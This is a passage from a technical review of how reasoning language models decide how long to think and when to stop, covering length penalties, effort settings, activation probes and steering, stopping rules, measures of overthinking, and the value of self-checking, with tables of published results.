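The penalty per token is β if the model solves a problem in all of its attempts, and half of β if it solves it in half of them. The solve rate in the formula can't fall below one divided by the number of attempts, so there is always some penalty per token.

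The following table compares the best lengths under three rules, again with p = 0.9 and c = 0.6, and with a base penalty of 0.0001 per token. For simplicity, the middle column uses an ordinary per-token penalty and leaves out FrogNano's logarithm and its allowance of unpenalized tokens.

| L | Flat price | Only correct answers pay | Price multiplied by solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,242 | 1,256 | 1,320 |
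| 2,000 | 2,197 | 2,339 | 2,773 |
| 4,000 | 1,622 | 2,576 | 3,389 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,886 | 2,877 |

The rules barely differ on the fastest task. On the slowest, they make the difference between a guess and nearly 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

ALP's weakness is that it bases the length penalty on solve rate, which measures how hard a problem is, while the best length depends on how much further reasoning would help. A problem the model can't solve at any length has the lowest solve rate, so ALP penalizes extra tokens least there, even though they don't help.

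In *Think Right*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use difficulty to decide how much of the model's reasoning to cut. Their method, TRAAC, has the model attempt each problem eight times and rates the problem easy, medium or hard by how many attempts succeed. It then makes a shortened copy of each attempt by removing the steps that the end-of-thinking token draws on least, with more steps removed for easy problems than for hard ones. The model writes a new answer from what remains.

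Training mixes the originals with the shortened copies. A copy that still leads to the correct answer gets a higher reward than the original because it is shorter, but if the cut broke the argument, the original gets the higher reward. The length bonus goes only to correct answers and depends on how a response's length compares with that of recent responses to problems of similar difficulty, so a long proof isn't compared with a short sum. Singh and colleagues introduced part of this design after a simpler bonus for short responses sharply reduced both length and accuracy.

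On four sets of test questions, TRAAC raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B from 39.8% to 48.2% and cut its average response from 7,600 tokens to 4,800. LC-R1, a rival method that removes the parts of the reasoning it classifies as invalid, cut responses to 1,900 tokens, but accuracy fell to 27.2%. The comparison with the untrained model probably makes TRAAC look better than it is. All responses had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 9,200 on AIME problems. Many of its responses must have been cut off, so some of TRAAC's accuracy gain may come from finishing within the limit.

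Other penalties come closer to rewarding brevity alone. RLOO-LP, also in Nohara and colleagues' comparison, reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how its length compares with that of other correct answers to the same problem. An answer of average length loses the same amount whether the average is 300 tokens or 30,000, so the pressure to shorten answers continues even as they all get shorter, and only a loss of correct answers can stop it.

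FrogNano's penalty also doesn't apply to the easiest tasks, where unnecessary checking is most wasteful, because Kim and colleagues discard any task that all eight attempts solve. The penalty instead trains the model to be brief on tasks that it sometimes fails.

### Budgets, labels and the price of stopping

Most methods for training adjustable effort combine a signal in the prompt with a reward or penalty that depends on length. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from 2025, take a keyword for low, medium or high effort in their instructions. Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling, released in July 2026, by varying both the instructions and the penalty per token from one attempt to the next. Inkling's effort scale runs continuously from 0 to just below 1, although the company's guide, *Thinking effort*, warns that a higher value doesn't always produce a longer or more accurate response.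 As in DeepSeek's method, the penalty per token at a given effort level is the same for every task, so the model has to judge how much thinking each task needs.

As a side effect of training, Inkling's reasoning also became terser over time, omitting words needed only for grammar, while its final answers stayed normal. The reward never specified this style. A per-token penalty encourages a model to use fewer tokens for each step as well as to take fewer steps, so a shorter response after training doesn't necessarily contain less reasoning.

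Beam's effort setting sets a budget for each attempt. At a given setting, the budget is the same for easy and hard tasks. An attempt that uses up its budget ends there and gets no reward for correctness, and a linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. The budget mainly trains the model to finish in time, and only the linear penalty gives it a reason to finish an easy task early.

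Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, can enforce a reasoning budget without any penalty in training. When the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the software stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer based on its reasoning so far. This limits computation, but the cutoff doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It comes at the same token whether the model is one step from a solution or has been repeating itself for pages.

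*KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) directly trains a model to judge whether a question needs reasoning. The 40-billion-parameter model, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, first writes a short assessment and then either reasons or answers at once. It learned this partly from about 3.5 million examples. For each question, the researchers took a vote among several model outputs on whether reasoning was needed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the response if the vote was yes, and DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, wrote it if the vote was no. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a justification of the choice. For 1% of the questions, the researchers ignored the vote and chose at random to give the model more varied cases. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both the choice and the answer.

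Unlike a length penalty, this gives the model an explicit lesson about each question. But the vote only records an opinion about whether the question needs reasoning, and doesn't measure whether reasoning makes this particular model more accurate. The model also chooses only whether to reason, and the length of its reasoning comes largely from imitating DeepSeek-R1.

Training can also reward or penalize the decision to stop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws images, inspects them and repairs them over several rounds. In the main version of the training, the model loses half a point for declaring a wrong image finished and gets no bonus for declaring a correct one finished. The expected reward for stopping is therefore negative unless the model is certain the image is correct. A second version adds a bonus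 for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one, which makes the expected reward for stopping positive whenever the image is more likely right than wrong.

Here the reward sets the decision threshold described in the previous section. Lowering the threshold reduced final accuracy from 82 to 79, as expected. The model declared 112 wrong images finished, which accounted for all but four of its failures. Each version was trained only once, so the three-point difference could be partly chance, but the pattern of failures is hard to explain except by premature stopping.

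### Accuracy can peak at an intermediate length

The formula for the best length assumes that more reasoning never makes accuracy worse. Nohara and colleagues tested whether this holds when training produces the longer reasoning. They used three small models: a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its responses), Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each one many times with the same data and number of steps, changing only the method or strength of length control. The resulting models differed in how long they typically reasoned. The researchers tested them on four sets of mathematics problems and, for the distilled model, two sets of programming tasks. Every version answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the differences.

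In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. The same model trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The distilled model's accuracy also peaked on all four mathematics sets and the programming tasks, under all three penalties that the researchers tried at a range of settings. Qwen3-1.7B was the exception, since the version trained without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

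The explanation is that the models' answers varied more as reasoning grew longer, not that longer reasoning led them to worse conclusions. Nohara and colleagues had each version answer every problem many times and took the most common answer. As average length grew, that answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. But a larger share of the answers differed from it.

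Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times with short reasoning, giving the correct answer 45 times and the same wrong answer 50 times. With longer reasoning, it gives the correct answer 40 times and many different wrong answers the other 60 times. The correct answer is now the most common one, but any single response is less likely to be correct.

Someone who runs a model many times and takes the majority answer might therefore prefer the version trained to reason longer, but someone who asks only once would do better with the intermediate version. For the second user, a moderate length penalty can improve accuracy as well as save tokens, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

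It is unclear how far this extends to larger models. The biggest model in the study has 4 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion, and it lost no accuracy on any of eight reasoning benchmarks as its effort value rose from 25 to 100. The two results don't contradict each other, because the DeepSeek test used one trained model at different settings, while the study compared separately trained models. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, and Nohara and colleagues know of no rule for choosing it in advance, so a developer who wants the peak has to train several versions and compare them.

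## What inside the model sets the length and the stopping point

A reasoning model stops thinking when it produces the end-of-thinking token. At every step, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. These scores depend on the model's training and on what it has computed so far for the question. Researchers have looked for signals that affect the scores, including signals present before the model writes its first reasoning token.

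### Predicting length from the question

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations at the point where a model has read the question but written nothing. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow. The questions came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems in five difficulty levels. They fitted the probe on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

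The researchers tested QwQ-32B and four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all five, the lengths predicted by the probe correlated with the actual lengths at above 0.8, and predictions from deeper layers were better. The correlation in the paper's leading example is 0.84, so the probe accounts for about 71% of the variation in length there.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance, but the probe alone doesn't show this. The activations might contain only information about the question's topic and difficulty, which correlate with reasoning length. A teacher can similarly predict which exam questions will take students longest, even if the students haven't planned how long to spend on each one.

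To test whether the activations affect length, the researchers changed them. They averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the other four. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of around 0.99 (1 means identical directions). Subtracting the same average from all four makes the vectors somewhat similar, but unrelated averages would give only about 0.5. The vectors were also longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens those levels took.

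The researchers then took the mean of the four vectors, multiplied it by a number between −0.2 and 0.2, and added it to the model's activations. This technique is called steering. The table shows the effect for four of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

| Model | Tokens at −0.2 | Tokens unsteered | Tokens at +0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2, 0 and +0.2 |
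| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 6%, 34%, 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15%, 51%, 50% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17%, 56%, 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48%, 61%, 56% |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every model, and adding it lengthened the reasoning in all but the 14-billion-parameter one. Strong negative steering also pushed three of the models below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. One of them, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, wrote 266 tokens of reasoning and scored 17%. The same model scored 47% on GPQA questions with no reasoning at all in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), so the steering must have damaged something besides the reasoning, perhaps the model's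 ability to give an answer in the required form.

Milder positive steering sometimes helped. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.3% to 67.1%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so the gain was 14 more correct attempts out of 240.

Sheng and colleagues steered the model at every layer and position, including throughout the reasoning. Their experiment therefore shows that this direction influences length while the model is working, but not that the model settles on a length at the start and keeps to it.

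### The effect on the end-of-thinking token

Steering changes length at least partly by changing the logit of the end-of-thinking token. Negative steering raised this logit and positive steering lowered it. These changes were much larger than those for randomly chosen tokens or for the token that ends the whole response. Positive steering also slightly raised the logits of words such as "wait", which often introduce a self-check.

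Changing the logit directly did not work as well, which suggests that the logit is not all that matters. The researchers multiplied it by 0.8 or by 2 and tested the models on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. At 0.8, the models wrote far more reasoning tokens (over 16,000 in some cases) and almost never gave a usable answer. At 2, most of them barely changed, but the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013 while its visible answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795. It had apparently moved its reasoning into the answer, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%.

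Sheng and colleagues infer that the change in the end-of-thinking token's logit results from planning rather than causing it. A simpler explanation is that multiplying the logit is crude, because it applies the same factor whether or not the model is near a sensible place to stop. Either way, the token can't shorten reasoning cleanly unless the rest of the model is ready to answer.

These models are all from early 2025, and most are Qwen models. The paper reports similar results for one Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the much larger models of late 2026 have the same kind of direction.

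### How models represent difficulty

The steering vectors came from differences between easy and hard problems, so the length direction may actually be a difficulty direction. Separate studies have found evidence that models represent difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell used linear probes to read difficulty from a model's activations with high accuracy, and Lee and colleagues found components that respond differently to easy and hard problems (both cited in Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*).

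Gjølbye and colleagues measured difficulty by how often 32 models solved each of 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They then used probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to compare six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. On programming problems, the probes predicted difficulty about equally well in both groups. A model can therefore represent difficulty without having learned to reason at length about hard problems, and training has to link that representation to the length of its reasoning.

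The same researchers tracked how activations move as a model writes. They measured how direct the path was by dividing the straight-line distance between its start and end by the distance travelled. Longer responses have less direct paths simply because they contain more steps. After correcting for length, the reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems (a median correlation of 0.41), while the ordinary models showed almost no relation. This suggests that harder programming problems change how reasoning models work, as well as how long they work.

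However, pushing activations along the difficulty direction did not change the shape of the path in proportion to the size of the push. A direction can therefore predict difficulty well without controlling everything that varies with difficulty. This is consistent with the steering results, which concerned length.

### Effort within a single token

Models also differ in how late in their layers they settle on each token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose this as a measure of effort. They convert the activations at every layer into a prediction of the next token and compare it with the final layer's prediction. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the two predictions first become similar in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. Common words such as "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while the number after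 an equals sign tends to settle late.

The researchers sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They sorted the responses into five groups by the proportion of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 with this proportion and −0.59 with response length. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the 2024 AIME, where the correlation between the proportion of deep-thinking tokens and accuracy was −0.66.

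Correlations across five averages can easily be high, because averaging removes most of the variation between responses. The groups also mix different questions, so an easy question could produce responses that are both short and correct. The proportion of deep-thinking tokens may still be a useful signal. Chen, Peng and colleagues used it to abandon unpromising responses early, and matched or beat an ordinary majority vote with about half the compute. But their software acted on the signal, so the result doesn't show that a model uses it to decide when to stop.

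### Confidence as a cause of behaviour

During reasoning, the quality of the current answer is a more direct guide to when to stop. Researchers can measure this by inserting the end-of-thinking token early, which forces the model to give a provisional answer. The probability of that answer, or how often it recurs over several tries, shows how confident the model is. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of a model's responses on MATH500 had reached their final answer by halfway through the reasoning.

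Again, outsiders can read this signal, but the model may not act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence affects behaviour. Its four-phase experiment uses a simpler decision, whether to answer a question or abstain.

In the first, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. They also separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words.

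The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor tested. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

For the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and took the difference between the two averages. Then they added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence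 lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions was 59% with low-confidence steering and 54% with high-confidence steering, which would fit if the extra answers were mostly to questions the model was less sure of.

In the last phase, the models had instructions to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. They abstained more often at higher thresholds, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they abstained on. But GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. With a threshold of only 46%, it abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%.

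This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, since changing the activations changed the decision. But the vector may contain a plain tendency to abstain as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. However, Gemma always picked its most probable option, so that shift is almost the same as the decision. The first phase helps separate confidence from a tendency to abstain, because it measured confidence before the models had the option to abstain.

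The experiment also doesn't test whether confidence controls how long a model reasons, because the answer was a single number. Confidence is also different from correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect response from Gemma, the best probe on its activations just before the answer ranks the correct one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### When another step is worth taking

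Suppose a model had a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. It would still need a rule for when to stop. *OS-Pruner* (2026) weighs expected improvement against extra cost, as a length penalty does in training, but at each point in the reasoning. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a formal rule. For a model in state m after t steps, define

Δ(m, t) = value of taking one more step and then acting optimally − value of stopping now

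The model should continue when Δ is positive and stop otherwise. If Δ is positive in some states and negative in others at the same step, no fixed number of steps can be optimal.

The words "and then acting optimally" matter because a step may be useful only for what it makes possible later. Suppose a provisional answer has a 60% chance of being right, and each further step carries a penalty equivalent to 5 percentage points of accuracy. The next step sets up an equation, which leaves the chance at 60%, and the step after that solves it, which raises the chance to 80%. Under a rule that counts only the next step's benefit, the model would stop immediately, because that step has a 5-point penalty and no gain. The optimal rule is to continue, because the two steps together gain 20 points for a penalty of 10. Further steps may therefore be worthwhile even when a model's confidence has stopped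 rising.

Δ is hard to estimate because it depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet done. *OS-Pruner* learns a stopping policy that reads the reasoning so far and leaves the underlying model unchanged. It cuts length by 20% to 60% on mathematics problems with little loss of accuracy.

### Stopping rules that read the model's signals

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use a signal the model already produces, the probability of the end-of-thinking token. At the end of each sentence, their method compares this with the probability of the most likely other token, and stops the reasoning if

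log(probability of continuing with that token / probability of stopping) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, ThinkBrake sets τ to 0.1, so reasoning ends if the best continuation is at most about 10% more probable than stopping. The ThinkBrake paper proves that this is equivalent to adding a small constant to the logit of the end-of-thinking token at the end of every sentence and then picking the most probable token. In the decision model's terms, ThinkBrake slightly lowers the threshold and uses the language model's own tendency to stop as the evidence.

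The effect is large for such a small change, possibly because models normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. An unmodified model can therefore continue past several points where stopping was the most likely choice, while ThinkBrake always stops at the first. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Accuracy without ThinkBrake | Accuracy with it | Change in reasoning tokens |
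| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | −26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | −18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | −15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | −8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | −30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | −13.5% |

Four of the six models used fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The two with the largest savings did lose accuracy, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost it mainly on hard problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 77% to 67%. This model's probability of stopping apparently rises before it finishes a hard problem.

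ESTAR uses provisional answers instead. Its simpler version repeatedly makes the model give an answer and records the probability of each possible answer, how often the leading answer has changed, and whether confidence is still rising. A small classifier uses these features to stop the reasoning when it estimates at least a 90% chance that further reasoning would leave the answer unchanged. On medical exam questions, this cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning from 2,412 tokens to 549, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On the 2025 AIME, it halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, or one problem out of 30.

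Checking at every step is impractical, so the full version trains the model to propose stopping points, and the classifier accepts or rejects each one. Across four question sets, average reasoning length fell from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, and accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.2%.

The classifier learns from completed responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues label a stopping point as safe if the provisional answer there matches the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on the place where the model's final answer first appears. Both labels use hindsight, which is legitimate in training as long as the resulting rule uses only information available at the time. But these labels treat later checking as waste whenever it confirms the answer, even though nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

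### How much a perfect rule could save

To find the upper limit for such methods, Guan and colleagues forced six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to give provisional answers throughout their reasoning. The 963 questions came from MATH500, GPQA Diamond, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and three years of the AIME. Each model reasoned about each question 16 times. The researchers cut every piece of reasoning roughly every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each cut.

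Two measures of overthinking start from the earliest point at which cutting off the reasoning gives the highest accuracy. The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after this point. Accuracy degradation is the accuracy at this point minus the accuracy after all the reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens, and its accuracy first peaks at 90% after 4,000 tokens and ends at 80%. The overthinking ratio is then 60%, and accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points.

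On average, the overthinking ratio was 64.3% and accuracy degradation was 9.03 points. The table shows both measures for each type of question, along with accuracy with full reasoning and with no reasoning.

| Questions | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.9 points | 13% | 67% |
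| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points | 69% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points | 37% | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.4 points | 26% | 62% |

The models wasted the largest share of tokens on MATH500, where the extra reasoning did the least harm. They lost the most accuracy on GPQA. Reasoning as a whole still roughly doubled average accuracy, from 36% to 72% (last two columns).

Both overthinking measures are probably too high, because they pick the best point after seeing the results. Suppose the model is right half the time at each of 20 cuts, so further reasoning makes no difference. With only 16 answers per cut, some cuts will look better than others by luck. The best of the 20 will average about 73% accuracy, so the measured accuracy degradation will be about 23 points even though there is none. More than half of the tokens will also seem wasted.

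Guan and colleagues found that raising the number of answers per cut from four to 16 lowered the overthinking ratio from 74.7% to 64.3% and accuracy degradation from 11.1 points to 9.0. Both were still falling as the number approached 16, so more answers would probably lower them further.

The method would rely on hindsight even with unlimited answers. A model that is unsure about a GPQA question may consider several of the four options in turn. If it favours the correct one for a while and then moves on, the method marks that moment as the best place to stop, although only someone with the answer key could have known that.

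The researchers also calculated the best possible results for three kinds of stopping rule. The table shows what each rule may do, the share of the full reasoning budget it needs to match full reasoning's accuracy of about 72%, and the highest accuracy it can reach.

| Rule | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose full reasoning or none for each question | 71% | 73% |
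| Choose a token limit for each question | 35% | 76% |
| Choose a stopping point for each response | 14% | 81% |

A plan made before reasoning starts can at best set one limit for all attempts at a question. The last rule's advantage comes from differences between those attempts. When a model reasoned about the same question twice, the overthinking ratio differed by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is chance, and the last rule can benefit from it most because it involves a separate choice for every response.

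One published method of each kind, including ThinkBrake, fell short of the corresponding limit. Song and colleagues had found a similar gap in their own test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Choosing the best stopping point in hindsight raised accuracy by 8% and cut reasoning tokens by 72%, while ThinkBrake cut the same model's tokens by about a quarter. Part of the gap may reflect poor use of the available signals, but no rule can close the part that depends on having the answer key.

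### Whether a model knows when to stop

A model knows when to stop, in any useful sense, only if it has the relevant information at that moment and responds to it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that models have this knowledge but that the usual way of generating text hides it.

Huang and colleagues had a model develop several lines of reasoning at once, rather than one, and repeatedly kept those with the highest average probability per token. In the lines that survived, the end-of-thinking token ranked first among the candidate tokens when it appeared. On 100 problems from MATH500, a search with four lines raised accuracy from 84% to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The chosen reasoning averaged 2,213 tokens, compared with 3,126 for random sampling.

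This evidence is better than a hindsight test in one respect, because the search uses only the model's own probabilities and not the answer key. But a model writing a single line of reasoning has no alternatives to compare. The search finds a shorter route by exploring several, so the token count of the chosen route understates the computation used.

The gain in accuracy may also come partly from a weak baseline. The baseline used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's choices more random than the 0.6 DeepSeek recommends. Sheng and colleagues used 0.6 and measured 92% accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all of MATH500 without search. That run averaged about 3,400 reasoning tokens, so the saving in length seems better supported than the gain in accuracy.

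Huang and colleagues then trained models on the short lines of reasoning that a related search had found. The trained models reasoned more briefly and more accurately, even when writing a single response. Models can therefore use information in their own probabilities to learn to stop earlier. But if they need this training to do so, the original models weren't acting on that information.

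## When models check their own work and what the checks achieve

Much of what a reasoning model writes after it reaches an answer is self-checking. A rule that stops reasoning early uses fewer tokens but misses any errors these checks would have caught.

### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) divided each response at the first candidate answer, the first line that states a possible answer to the question. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked the candidate answers, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of the 426 marks they inspected.

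Depending on the model, between 17% and 48% of the tokens came after the first candidate answer. These later tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the steps from one candidate answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or made a right answer wrong. Accuracy rose in all eight models, so corrections outnumbered new errors. The 2% figure understates the value of the checks, because most of the answers they confirmed were already right.

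Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, so they could measure how much the reasoning after that point helped. Average length fell from 15,125 tokens to 10,601, and accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of the loss may come from the detector mistaking an intermediate result for an answer. The model therefore used about 4,500 more tokens per question to gain 3.8 points. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, those tokens would cost 18 cents a question, or nearly $5 for each additional correct answer.

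A model's answer can also stop changing before the model writes it down. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to give a provisional answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded when it last changed. The table shows results for two of the models on four kinds of task. In the last two kinds, the "answer" is a search query or a choice of tool.

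| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Tokens after last change, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, gpt-oss-20b at high effort | Tokens after last change, gpt-oss-20b at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 36% | 56% | 47% |
| Numerical answer | 19% | 43% | 10% | 40% |
| Search query | 54% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Choice of tool | 98% | 41% | 87% | 53% |

(The token shares seem to cover only responses in which the answer changed at some point.)

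Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, but that average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on about four in five problems with numerical answers. Reasoning clearly matters for those problems, even if the last 40% of it usually doesn't. On harder questions, including the 2026 AIME, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer.

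Like the labels used to train stopping rules, both studies identify the unneeded tokens only in hindsight.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a model's answers are wrong with probability e. A check repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. The average gain in accuracy, after subtracting the cost of the check c, is

gain = e × r − (1 − e) × s − c

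The check is worth running if this is positive. Dividing the cost of the check by the value of a correct answer puts c in the same units as accuracy. At Fable 5.2's price, a 1,000-token check costs 4 cents, which equals one percentage point of accuracy for someone who would pay $4 for a correct answer.

The next table assumes that a free check repairs 60% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones.

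| Error rate before the check | Points gained from repairs | Points lost from spoiled answers | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 18.0 | 2.1 | 15.9 |

The same check helps when a model's error rate is 10% and does harm when it is 4%, even if the effort of checking is ignored. The break-even error rate is (s + c)/(r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers the check corrects, s is the share of right answers it spoils, and c is the effort of checking, expressed as an equivalent loss of accuracy. The break-even rate is 4.8% if c is zero and 6.3% if c is one percentage point. A model that gets better at a task without getting better at checking should therefore check less.

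Repeating the check has the same limit. The first check lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.7%, a second would lower it to 5.5% and a third to 5.0%. Further checks would bring it closer to 4.8% but never below. This calculation is optimistic because it gives every check the same 60% chance of fixing an error, while a model's repeated attempts tend to share the same errors.

Choosing which answers to check can help more than checking again. Suppose the answers with the 10% average error rate fall into two equal groups, one with a 1% error rate and the other with 19%. Checking everything still raises accuracy by 3.3 points. Checking only the group with the 19% error rate raises it by 4.5 points with half as many checks, because the model no longer changes right answers to wrong ones in the group that was almost always right.

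Kang and colleagues found that their models produced more candidate answers per response on the easier problem sets than on AIME problems. This is the opposite of what the reasoning above implies, which is that models should check most on hard problems because they make the most errors there. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether later reasoning was likely to repair an error. Letting Qwen3-8B continue to a third candidate answer on those questions recovered 0.9 of the 3.8 lost points, using about 800 extra tokens.

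The formula counts only changes to the answer, but a check that finds a problem without fixing it can still be useful if the model warns the user.

### Rereading without reasoning training

Before 2025, researchers generally found that language models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside help. The models in those studies had no training in long reasoning and checked their work only when someone told them to.

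In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on five models answering without extended thinking, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 1,025 college-level materials science questions, looked for problems in each answer, and then revised it. The revisions made 342 correct answers wrong and 233 wrong answers correct, lowering accuracy by a net 2.1 percentage points. In a separate comparison with ordinary prompting, self-correction lowered the accuracy of four of the five models.

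These counts give rough values for the formula. If the first answers were about as accurate as the same models' answers under ordinary prompting, one third of them were wrong. Under that assumption, the models corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and changed about 10% of their right answers to wrong ones, so checking would raise accuracy only if more than 42% of first answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and only 1.1 on hard ones, which fits this account.

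In 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model criticised the solution for a nonexistent fault and then "fixed" it. The instruction to look for problems may have encouraged this. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. Zhang and colleagues point out that judging a solution in this field takes nearly the same knowledge as producing one, so a model that lacks the knowledge will probably fail at both.

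### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models check their work without being told to, and in Kang and colleagues' tests these checks helped slightly on balance. This differs from the materials-science result, but the questions were not the same, and no one asked the reasoning models to find fault with their answers.

However, reasoning training seems to improve a model's first candidate answer much more than the reasoning that follows it. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reasoning rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

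Training models to imitate other models' checks also mainly improved their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on correct solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later repairs for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer. The researchers suggest that the longer examples help by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

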